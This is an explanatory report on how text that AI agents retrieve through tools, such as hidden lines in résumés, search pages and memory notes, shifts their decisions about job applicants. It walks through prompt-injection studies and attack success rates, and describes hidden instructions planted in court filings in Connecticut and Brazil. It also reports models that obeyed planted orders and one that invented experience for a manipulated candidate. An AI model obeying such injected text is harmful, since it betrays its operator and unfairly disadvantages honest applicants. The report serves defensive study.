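# How Text Retrieved Through Tools Biases AI Agents' Decisions About People

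## How text from tools reaches a decision about a person

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a web search, a file reader or a database, and uses the results to decide or act. An agent can screen job applicants, sort patients by urgency or assess insurance claims. In each of these jobs it works from text that its operator did not write, such as résumés, web pages, records and notes from earlier sessions. That text can change what happens to the person, sometimes because an outsider planted it for that purpose and sometimes because the model gives weight to text that is irrelevant to the decision.

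Whether a text was hostile, whether it changed the decision, and whether the change affected groups of people unequally are questions that need separate answers. An applicant's hidden instruction to give the top score may have no effect. A news page written with no hostile intent may lower older applicants' scores and leave younger applicants' scores unchanged.

### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to screen applicants for a nursing post. Its staff instruct the agent to compare each applicant with the job description, give a score from 1 to 10, and shortlist anyone who gets 7 or more. Those instructions and the job description enter the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output.

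The agent then opens an applicant's résumé. A file reader converts the PDF to plain text and adds it to the context. The résumé lists a little-known training college, so the agent runs a web search, and the search tool adds a page of results, some about the college and some about the surrounding town. Next, the agent checks its memory, which holds notes that it or a recruiter saved earlier, and finds a March note that the applicant had asked about parking. The agent then writes a score. Everything that came in through a tool (the résumé, the search results, the note) is retrieved text.

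Researchers often study the last step by itself. In the hiring simulation in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the model plays a hiring manager. It receives a job description and, under a new heading, a summary of the applicant, then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 for competence, agency and fit. A working agent takes in text from more sources. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, lists retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, installed skills, tool descriptions and messages from other agents. It models the agent's next action as a function of the user's request and all the context so far. Text can therefore affect what the agent reads next as well as the score it gives. In the nurse's case, one line of the résumé led to the search, which brought in pages about a town.

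### A single sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. It uses the tokens so far to compute which token is likely to come next. The agent's whole context is one long sequence of tokens.

OpenAI (2025) shows the layout in its guide to the "harmony" format, which its gpt-oss models use. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header that names a role, the content and a closing marker. The role can be system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. When the model calls a tool, the surrounding program stops the model, runs the tool, writes the result into a new message under the tool's name, and passes the entire sequence back to the model. The model therefore receives the hospital's instructions, the résumé, the search results and the note about parking as one sequence of tokens, which includes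 the role labels between them.

The model receives the documents in sequence, and their order alone can affect its decision. In the hiring audit *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second.

When instructions conflict, the roles are ranked: system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. The model follows this ranking to the extent that training has taught it to. Anthropic similarly asks Claude, in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, to treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information and not as commands. In both cases the model learns to distinguish instructions from material to be read, and nothing in the sequence enforces that distinction.

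In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a language model has no such mechanism because internally it only ever predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores a CV containing a hidden order to approve the candidate. The hidden order is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads and meant to make the model serve the aims of whoever wrote it instead of the user's task. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) expresses this weakness as *F*(*p*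 ‖ *d*), where the model *F* runs on the task prompt *p* with the outside data *d* appended, and nothing prevents *d* from containing instructions.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how firmly models hold the distinction they learn between roles. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. On average, the classifier gave that text an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, so the text's style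 affected the result more than its label did.

The line often holds against crude attacks. When the same researchers hid a fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, most models obeyed it in 0 to 2% of attempts, though one did so in 26%. Conflicts between sources are harder for models to handle. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark, IHEval, on which performance dropped sharply when instructions of different rank conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and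 data in one shared space without an enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare the failures can become. Later sections on filtering and on limiting what text can decide discuss the defences.

A model that ignores every planted instruction could still be swayed by retrieved text, most of which contains no instructions. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked models to choose between a more and a less cautious option in everyday workplace decisions. Before each decision, they gave the models an account of something going badly or well, without telling them to use it. When the account came as a tool's response, four of five models still became more cautious after bad news and less cautious after good news. The fifth became less cautious after bad news.

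### The decision shift

To find out how much a text mattered, one runs the same case with it and without it:

*decision shift (x, c) = average decision about x with c − average decision about x without c*

Here *x* is a person, *c* is one piece of retrieved text, and the rest of the context stays the same. The decision can be a score, or a yes or no counted as 1 or 0, in which case the average is the shortlisting rate. One run with the text and one without it are too few, because a model's output varies and the same file can pass once and fail the next time. If the agent shortlists the nurse in 12 of 20 runs without the note about parking and in 8 of 20 with it, the shift is −20 percentage points. Part of that shift could be chance, which the section on measurement discusses. Zheng and colleagues define their effect the same way, as the choice rate with the added passage minus the rate without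 it.

Each shift is defined for one person and one text, and shifts can follow quite different patterns across people. Suppose four applicants are equally qualified, two from group A and two from group B, and the agent shortlists each of them half the time. A search then adds one irrelevant text to every file. The rates in this table are invented.

| Applicant | No added text | Canteen menu | Story about a failed hire | Crime report from another city |
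|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 80% | 35% | 45% |
| A2 | 50% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| B1 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| B2 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 35% | 35% |

The canteen menu moves A1 up 30 points and A2 down 30. The story about a failed hire moves everyone down 15 points, which is an error but affects everyone equally. The crime report moves group A down 5 points and group B down 25. This 20-point difference is a group gap, meaning a difference between two groups in outcomes, or in the size of the decision shift, when qualifications are the same. An auditor who looked only at the averages would miss the menu's effect and could not distinguish the story's effect from the crime report's.

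Experiments have found each of these patterns, though mostly on tasks other than hiring. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before test questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by much more. Mistral-Large-3's average accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 3 points, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of those questions fell by 53 points, after a correction for random variation. On two of the benchmarks, the changes in one model were essentially uncorrelated with those in another. If hiring works the same way, nobody could predict from the files alone which applicant an irrelevant page would hurt.

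Zheng and colleagues found that added passages shifted models' workplace decisions in a common direction. Without a passage, the eight models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time. Bad news lowered that share by about 25 percentage points, and good news raised it by about as much. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 50% to under 1% after bad news. The researchers tested the effect of reasoning at length in only one model, Qwen3-32B, and the shifts grew. Its written reasoning included a caveat that the passage was limited evidence but still used it to justify the choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements shifted by 30% or more in some cases.

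*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added gibberish and false sums to moral choices between groups of people. Llama 3.3 70B changed its preferences between richer and poorer people under every kind of nonsense, and its preferences between the sexes when gibberish came first. GPT-5.2's preferences on age and sex stayed stable, but it shifted in favour of richer people. Choosing between people in a moral dilemma is quite different from shortlisting them, but these results show that meaningless text can shift a model's preferences towards one group. Ordinary pages can also bias answers, even without an attacker. *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents gave more stereotyped answers once they could search Wikipedia or the web.

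### Intent, form and relevance

One has to ask what the author wanted, whether the text is an order or information, and whether it is relevant to the decision, because who wrote the text and whether the agent should have used it cannot be inferred from the size of a shift. Each of the three answers can vary while the other two stay fixed, as some possible contents of the nurse's file show.

| Text | Author's intent | Form | Relevance to the decision |
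|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden line telling the model to give the top score | Influence the agent | Order | None |
| Invisible list of skills the applicant lacks | Influence the agent | Information | Relevant if it were true |
| Recruiter's note to ignore the old CV and use the new one | Correct the file | Order | Relevant |
| Register entry showing that a nursing licence has lapsed | Keep a public record | Information | Relevant and unfavourable |
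| Note that the applicant asked about parking | Prepare for a visit | Information | None |

The hidden line and the invisible list are adversarial text, even if they fail, because someone placed them to change the agent's decision. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish instruction injection, which plants an order, from data injection, which plants content without an order. Over 90% of the injections they found in real résumés were data injections. The next section examines this finding.

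If the note about parking changes the score, it is an innocent distraction, because it has nothing to do with nursing and nobody placed it there to influence the agent. A similar division goes back at least to *Caution for the Environment* (2024), which studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. It divided what is on the screen into content that is useful for the goal and content that distracts from it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes such distraction as a setting in which the user and agent are both benign but unrelated content misleads the agent, and distinguishes it from deliberate "environment injection".

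Intent is hard to establish because honest and malicious authors can use the same words. A recruiter who writes that the agent should ignore the old CV is correcting the file, while an applicant who puts the same sentence in an attachment may be trying to hide a dismissal. Suspicious vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to intent. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a dataset in which harmless instructions use the same verbs as attacks, including "ignore", "disregard" and "override". Its quoted passages contain 1,010 malicious instructions and 858 harmless ones. A detector can still learn from what is being requested, since requests for a model to reveal its system prompt are rare in honest documents.

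The wording of a piece of information reveals little about the intent behind it. A list of skills in white type on a white page looks the same as an honest list once the file reader has turned it into plain text, because the colour is gone. A favourable article about the training college reads the same whether a reporter or the applicant's cousin wrote it. Evidence of intent comes from who was able to write to the source and whether a human reader could have seen the text.

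A text can be on topic and still be irrelevant to a decision. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such text with shopping tasks in which the single correct answer was the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. Reviews of packaging and appearance could not change that answer, yet across five models they more than doubled the probability of choosing the inferior product. Praise for the inferior product raised that probability by 19 points and criticism raised it by 17, so mentioning the product mattered far more than whether the review was favorable. Whether this applies to decisions about people is an open question, but it is a reason not to assume that an unflattering, irrelevant page lowers a person's score.

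Relevant unfavourable information should lower a candidate's score. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a software engineering post a mean score of 72.0 over 20 runs. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the mean fell to 59.5. This large drop was appropriate, since an agent that gave a nurse the same score with and without a valid licence would be no use to a hospital. The audit also found that a model may change a score without changing its shortlist recommendation, so the size of a shift depends on which output one measures.

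Relevant information can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose an agent deducts 10 points for a lapsed licence from applicants in one group and 30 from equally qualified applicants in another. The agent is right to count the licence, but it should deduct the same amount for both groups. Checking the licence register for some applicants but not others is wrong for the same reason.

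## Hidden text in job applicants' résumés

Unlike most texts an agent retrieves, a résumé comes from the person being assessed. An applicant who expects a language model to read the file can hide text meant only for the model, using white type or letters too small to see. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineering applicant's résumé only because he had changed all the type to black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

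Applicants hid text in their résumés before employers used language models. Applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to collect and sort applications, often ran crude keyword searches, and some candidates scattered invisible keywords through the page to match them (Dodds, 2025, *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*). A count of hidden text therefore measures how many attempts were made, including some aimed at older software, but not whether any of them changed a decision.

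### How many résumés contain it

The largest count of résumés with hidden text comes from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 of its résumés for text that a machine can extract but a person cannot see, and a detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. It flagged 993 of the 83,277 résumés (1.19%) from a product that matches applicants to jobs, in data covering July 2024 to November 2025. It flagged 1,037 of the 113,405 résumés (0.91%) from employers' tracking systems, in data going back to July 2019.

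The researchers call this a lower bound because their detector may miss cases, but it also raises false alarms. Their manual check suggested that about 86% of its flags are correct. If that holds in both datasets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags are real, so it is safer to describe the rate as "about 1%" than as "at least 1%".

In the tracking data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching data, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they tested neither explanation.

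Their abstract nevertheless describes the practice as increasing. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's announcement of the study, reports that the estimated number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. For that to happen while the rate fell by a third, the total number of résumés passing through the product must have grown about tenfold. Employers have more résumés with hidden text to deal with, but the typical applicant was no more likely to send one. By the end of 2025, the rate in the tracking data had returned to its pre-2024 level.

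Data injection, which contains no instructions, made up 90.5% of the cases in the matching data and 95.7% in the tracking data. Lists of skills were the most common kind, and other applicants hid work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The remaining cases were about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400. About 60% of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions and then praising the applicant, and about 28% were bare requests. The researchers found none of the machine-optimised strings of near-gibberish that appear in academic work on prompt injection.

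Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hiding data to hiding commands because data works on more kinds of software. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields for skills, jobs and education, then match those fields to the job's requirements. An extra skill goes into the skills field, but a command fits no field and may drop out at that stage. The oldest cases, from 2019, support this explanation. Their hidden text was mostly skills and experience, and the software reading it then was more likely to match keywords than to follow instructions.

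### Differences between applicants

The rate varies little across kinds of applicants. In the matching data it was 1.26% for applicants with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's. Applicants with doctorates had the lowest rates, about 0.6% in both datasets, but those figures are based on seven résumés in one and five in the other. Entry-level and executive applicants were above average, and managers were below it. Rates were somewhat higher in Asia (1.29%) and Europe (1.23%) than in North America (1.01%). Technology had by far the most cases because it had so many applicants, and its rate was close to the average.

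These differences are of no practical use to a recruiter. The gap between Asia and North America is three résumés in a thousand, and an employer who distrusted applicants from Asia on that basis would be wrong about almost 99 in every 100. Some of the gap may also come from the detector, which can mistakenly flag decorative text and fragments left by document converters. People in different countries may use different templates and converters. The researchers warn against using the figures to prejudge individuals. The categories cover only education, experience, seniority, location and type of work, so the data cannot be used to compare applicants by race or sex.

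### Why other figures are higher

The Star reports that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and processes some 300 million applications a year, put the share at 1% for the first half of 2025, close to the hireEZ figure.

Part of the difference comes from which résumés the firms count. Max Leaming, who leads data science at ManpowerGroup, told Dodds that the 10% applies to résumés scanned by the company's new AI system, and that the share of all its résumés is probably a "single digit percentage". ManpowerGroup also counts hidden text, whereas hireEZ's detector discards hidden text that looks accidental. That can explain only a little of the gap, since only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés had any suspicious text before this filtering. The rest probably comes from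 who sends résumés to a staffing firm and how. Leaming pointed out that recruiters and résumé-sending services may add the text themselves, since some of them earn money when an application succeeds.

The figure is much higher in a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), in which 41% of US job seekers said they had used prompt injections, described in the survey as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters. Recruiting News Network gives the sample as 1,200. The survey figure is the share of people who have ever hidden text, while the detectors' figures are the share of files that contain it. Both could be right only if people who hide text do so in about one application in forty, assuming they apply as often as everyone else. It seems likelier that many respondents understood the term loosely, perhaps as any tailoring of a résumé for software. The detectors' figures are the relevant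 ones for an employer who wants to know how many incoming files contain hidden text.

### What one sentence does to a ranking

The hireEZ study did not test whether hidden text helped any applicants. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to try attacks on live systems because this could have harmed real applicants. Evidence of an effect therefore has to come from experiments.

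In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support post that required five years of experience. In the equal pool every applicant had five years, and in the unequal pool half had five and half had ten. The résumés shared a template, and the researchers shuffled their order in each of 100 rounds. They then added one sentence to one résumé, without adding any qualification. The sentence was either descriptive (a claim that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified) or instructive (an order to place the candidate above all the others whatever the résumé contained).

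They measured the effect in two ways:

*rank gain = place when nobody's résumé has the sentence − place when this résumé has it*

*success rate = share of rounds in which the rank gain is above zero*

Rank gain is a decision shift measured in places, with the sign reversed so a rise is positive. An applicant who moves from seventh to second has a rank gain of 5. The table gives the average rank gain for a single added sentence.

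| Applicant with the sentence | Model | Descriptive: gain | Descriptive: success | Instructive: gain | Instructive: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86% | 4.1 | 85% |
| Equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 60% |
| Unequal pool, 10 years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 59% | 2.0 | 79% |
| Unequal pool, 10 years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 14% | 1.0 | 49% |
| Unequal pool, 5 years | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 41% | 6.5 | 93% |
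| Unequal pool, 5 years | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 7% | 2.6 | 46% |

A gain of 4.2 places is close to the maximum in the equal pool. The average place among ten applicants is 5.5, so a sentence that always put the applicant first would gain 4.5 places on average. It would raise the applicant's place in 90% of rounds, because an applicant who is already first cannot rise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one sentence of empty praise came close to both maximums. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often obeyed the order.

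With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the instructive sentence, an applicant who just met the requirement usually finished ahead of all five people with twice the experience. This is more serious than the researchers suggest when they write that less experienced applicants can occasionally outrank better ones. The five less experienced applicants in a pool of ten would have an average place of eighth at worst, if they filled the bottom half, so a gain of 6.5 places means an average of 1.5 or better.

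The effect also varied widely between rounds. Under DeepSeek-V3.2, the descriptive sentence moved less experienced applicants up 3.0 places on average, but they rose in only 41% of rounds. In the rest, their rank stayed the same or fell, so the average gain in the rounds where they rose must have been more than seven places. An applicant who used the sentence could get no benefit or rise to the top of the list.

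### When more applicants add the sentence

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so one applicant can rise only if others fall. When one applicant in the equal pool rises by 4.2 places, the other nine each fall by just under half a place on average. But if the employer interviews only the top three, the only one harmed may be the applicant who would have come third, who did nothing wrong and has no way of finding out what happened.

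Suppose a model ranks every applicant who has the hidden sentence above every applicant who does not, and otherwise leaves the order alone. If *k* of ten equally qualified applicants have the sentence, each of them gains (10 − *k*)/2 places on average and each of the others loses *k*/2, so as the practice spreads, those who use it gain less and the others lose more. Without any hidden text, each applicant has a 30% chance of ranking in the top three.

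| Applicants with the sentence | Average gain for each | Average loss for each of the others | Top-three chance with the sentence | Top-three chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 38% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | – | 30% | – |

Once all ten applicants have the hidden sentence, each has the same chance as at the start, because the sentence no longer distinguishes anyone. Until then, the honest applicants are at a disadvantage. Three applicants with the sentence are enough to fill a shortlist of three and exclude the other seven.

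Baxi and colleagues added the sentence to between one and ten résumés and ran 30 rounds for each combination. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains fell steadily as more résumés included it, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the instructive sentence but barely responded to the descriptive one, however many résumés included it. In the pool of applicants with unequal experience, the researchers added the sentence only to the more experienced applicants' résumés or only to the less experienced applicants' résumés. The benefit again shrank as more of the group used it.

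Crowding alone would not lower the success rate this much. In the arithmetic above, two-thirds of the eight applicants with the sentence still rise, because at least one of the two honest applicants had ranked ahead of them. The near-zero rate suggests that the model also gives the sentence less weight when almost every file contains it, though the experiment did not test why.

The difference matters to an applicant deciding whether to add the sentence too. If crowding were the only force, adding it would help just as much however many others had done so. An applicant who left it out while nine others used it would rank last, and adding it would raise their average rank to 5.5, the same 4.5-place gain the first person got. If the sentence loses influence as it spreads, an applicant who leaves it out loses few places, because it barely moves the others up.

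Real applicant pools are far from that point. At the hireEZ rates, a job post with 500 applicants would receive about five résumés with hidden text, and about one in three such posts would receive a résumé with a hidden instruction. In the experiment, adding the sentence helped an applicant most under these conditions.

The experiment covered only one job, ten applicants and two models, and it measured applicants' quality only by years of experience. The models received the résumés as raw text, so the results show how a sentence affects a model that receives it, but not whether a hidden sentence would reach the model. The researchers also did not test a neutral sentence of the same length, which would have separated the effect of praise from the effect of any added text.

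### Hidden skills and invented jobs

Baxi and colleagues tested hidden praise and orders, but in most real cases the hidden text lists skills and experience. Mu, Liu and colleagues tested that kind of text in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025). They asked models to rate each of 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text to the profile and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose.

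On ten of the twelve model settings, hidden keywords from the job posting succeeded in 7% to 23% of cases, an invented job in 17% to 46%, and false text saying the employer had relaxed the requirements in 33% to 98%. On most settings, keywords were the least effective of the four attacks, and the false text about requirements was the most effective. Adding keywords, applicants' favourite method, therefore seems weak against a language model, although it may still work on a keyword filter, which this experiment did not include.

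The two exceptions were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to the minimum, where every attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. On GPT-5 mini, keywords raised the rating in 94% of cases at minimal reasoning and in 9% at high reasoning. Employers using the same model could therefore have had very different screeners, depending on whether they chose the cheaper, faster setting. That quite different texts all succeeded so often also raises doubt about what the success rate measures. Mu and colleagues counted every rise in rating without subtracting how often an unchanged profile's rating would rise on a second run, and they had no neutral text for comparison.

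A further check suggests that the attacks also worked for clearly unsuitable candidates, not just borderline ones. Three people with hiring experience rated 61 pairs and all agreed that 19 were unsuitable. Averaged over models and attacks, the models accepted about 5% of those 19 without hidden text and 42% with it. Across all 61 pairs, however, the three people agreed only slightly better than chance. The models also disagreed with each other. On one set of 463 pairs without hidden text, a DeepSeek model accepted 80% of the candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20%, so for many applicants the employer's choice of model would matter more than a hidden list of keywords.

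More reasoning helped in most of these comparisons, but it can also make a manipulated recommendation more convincing. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) asked two versions of Qwen 3 30B to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job. Without hidden text, both chose a candidate with a doctorate in computational linguistics. When a business graduate who had worked only as a supermarket cashier had a hidden instruction in his file, both recommended him instead. The standard version invented technical experience for him, which a recruiter could have caught by checking the CV. The reasoning version kept closer to the facts and argued that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. This is a single case and gives no success rate, but it shows how a recruiter could approve a manipulated recommendation because it looks sensible.

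*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that every injected résumé manipulated the undefended screener. However, that screener was a simulation programmed to obey text that matched certain patterns, so the result is not evidence of how any language model would behave.

### Whether it works on employers

Evidence from actual hiring consists of anecdotes. One recent graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé, and six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But she sent the two sets of applications at different times and perhaps to different kinds of employer, and a reporter looking for people who tried the trick is more likely to hear from those it seemed to help. Another applicant, Fame Razak, received five interview invitations within days of adding a hidden line,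 but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. The applicant whose résumé text Taylor had turned black did not get the job.

People in the industry are sceptical of the tactic. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been "okay" two years earlier and were now "incredibly slim", because modern systems extract only the parts of a résumé that the employer considers important. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not name a legitimate tracking system on which it would work, and said most show recruiters all the text, including the hidden part. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, had earlier been less dismissive, saying that white-font text does work but might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one, according to Fortune (2024).

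Leaming works for a company that benefits from appearing hard to fool, and some prompts did get past its systems and were discovered only later. His account is still compatible with the experiments, because Baxi and colleagues gave the model the sentence directly, while Leaming describes software that removes it before it reaches the model. An employer with such software may be safe even if its model is easily manipulated, but one who pastes whole résumés into a chatbot depends entirely on the model to ignore hidden text.

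Employers also cannot assume that newer models resist hidden text better. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning gave way to it far more often than the older GPT-4o-mini. However, most models resisted the crude hidden command in the web-page test described earlier. The newest models in the résumé experiments date from 2025, so the attack success rates should not be taken as estimates for the systems that employers can buy at the end of 2026.

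### Whether applicants are to blame

Recruiters disagree about how to judge applicants who hide text in their résumés. Natalie Park, who recruits for the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time, because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Taylor said some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius and others deceitful.

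Applicants who defend the practice appeal mostly to fairness between themselves and employers. Razak thought that if agencies may use AI to read CVs, he may write for the AI. Tom Oliver, the applicant Taylor had caught, said that no human would otherwise see his application and that he only needed a first chance. The recruiter Deepali Vyas also sides with the candidates, in a column excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026). She blames hiring systems that reward people who know how to talk to machines over people who can do the job.

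Hidden text harms other applicants more than it harms the employer, to whom these arguments are addressed. If ten applicants are equally good and one rises through a hidden sentence, the employer still hires someone equally good, but the other nine are less likely to get the job. They also face an automated screener, and they never agreed to compete this way. Vyas's complaint applies to hidden text too, since it rewards the same skill in talking to machines that she objects to. Baxi and colleagues add that applicants with less access to coaching or AI tools may be left behind. The case for leniency is stronger where a screener would wrongly discard a qualified person. An applicant who gets past a keyword filter by adding a hidden list of skills they really have deceives nobody about their ability. The hireEZ researchers did not verify what the résumés contained, so nobody knows how many of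 the hidden lists were true.

It is also uncertain who put the text there. Zhang and colleagues call the flagged résumés "malicious", but one of them, Tianlong Chen, told Kingery that they do not ascribe malicious intent to the applicants, some of whom may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. Leaming's point about recruiters and résumé services raises the same doubt. An employer who automatically rejects every flagged résumé will therefore punish some applicants for text added by a template, recruiter or résumé service, and others because of false alarms, which would account for about 280 of the 2,030 flags at the accuracy the researchers measured. Asking the applicant, as Taylor did when he phoned Oliver, takes a few minutes and can separate these cases.

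## Hidden instructions in court filings and scientific papers

Some people hide instructions in court filings, in the United States and Brazil, and in scientific papers awaiting review. The instructions are meant for any software that might help a judge, an opponent or a reviewer read the document. Most job applicants who hide text in a résumé hide information, such as extra skills, rather than instructions. Judges publish reasons for their decisions, which employers seldom do, so the court cases also show how an institution deals with hidden text that had no effect.

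### A plaintiff's white text in Connecticut

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He asked for a default, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded as the rules require, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed another motion for default, with instructions in tiny white type under the heading and again at the end. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reprints the passage from the court's decision. Elliott told any AI model reviewing the motion to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

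Someone working for the court found the hidden text without software, after noticing that this motion and one other filing had more white space than the rest of Elliott's papers, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say it was the judge himself, Walter Spader Jr., reading on paper. The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. After that, he hid a line of nonsense in another filing. On the morning of the hearing, he hid a greeting to whoever might find it and a link to a video.

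Elliott said the later messages were jokes and the first was an audit, because he suspected that nobody was really reading his filings. He told 404 Media that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI would encounter it and so confirm that the court was using one. In fact, the court used no AI and a person discovered the text anyway. Elliott's account also leaves out that a model following the instruction would have given a clerk or judge a summary slanted towards him. The instruction would also have been a poor audit, because a favourable ruling could equally have come from a judge who found the motion persuasive. A request to include some odd but harmless word would have exposed the use of AI without helping either side.

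Spader issued his decision on 6 August. He wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. He nevertheless found that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He compared it to an *ex parte* communication, in which one party approaches the judge privately and the other has no chance to answer. He also asked readers to imagine a party sending an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror during a trial.

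The comparison explains why the court did not need to show any effect. A private letter to a judge is improper even if the judge throws it away, because the opponent could not reply to it. Hidden text is worse in one respect, because a judge can disclose a private letter but may not know that someone has interfered with a summary.

Connecticut had changed its court rules in June 2026 to cover what AI produces. Ward (2026) explains in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* that anyone who files a document now vouches that they have checked any citations and evidence that came from a generative model. Spader acknowledged that nobody drafting the rule had thought of a litigant who manipulates the input to someone else's model. He relied instead on the good faith that every filer certifies and on the court's inherent power over its own proceedings.

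The sanction was mild. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office, but he paid no fine and his case continues. He objected that a scanner could still pick up light-grey text from a printed page. That may be true, but he used white type, which doesn't show when printed on white paper, so the sanction prevents what he did.

It is unclear whether the order would have worked on a court that did use AI. 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When asked whether the file contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it, but a model's account of what influenced it is weak evidence. This was also a single test, without a comparison to a copy of the motion that lacked the white text. The clerk had already refused the same request, so there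 may have been good reason to refuse it regardless.

### A labour claim in Brazil

Spader cited a Brazilian decision from three months earlier, which he had read in a translation by Google's Gemini. The Brazilian judge had quoted the hidden instruction in full, so Gemini received a command addressed to AI systems in a document that had a legitimate reason to include it. A filter that rejected every document containing such a command would also have rejected this decision.

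The case was an employment claim in the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. A worker asked the court to recognise that he had been an employee and to award him about R$842,500 in severance, overtime and hazard pay. His two lawyers put a line of white text on the petition's white background. The line, which Sagin reproduces in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, was an instruction to any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever command it received.

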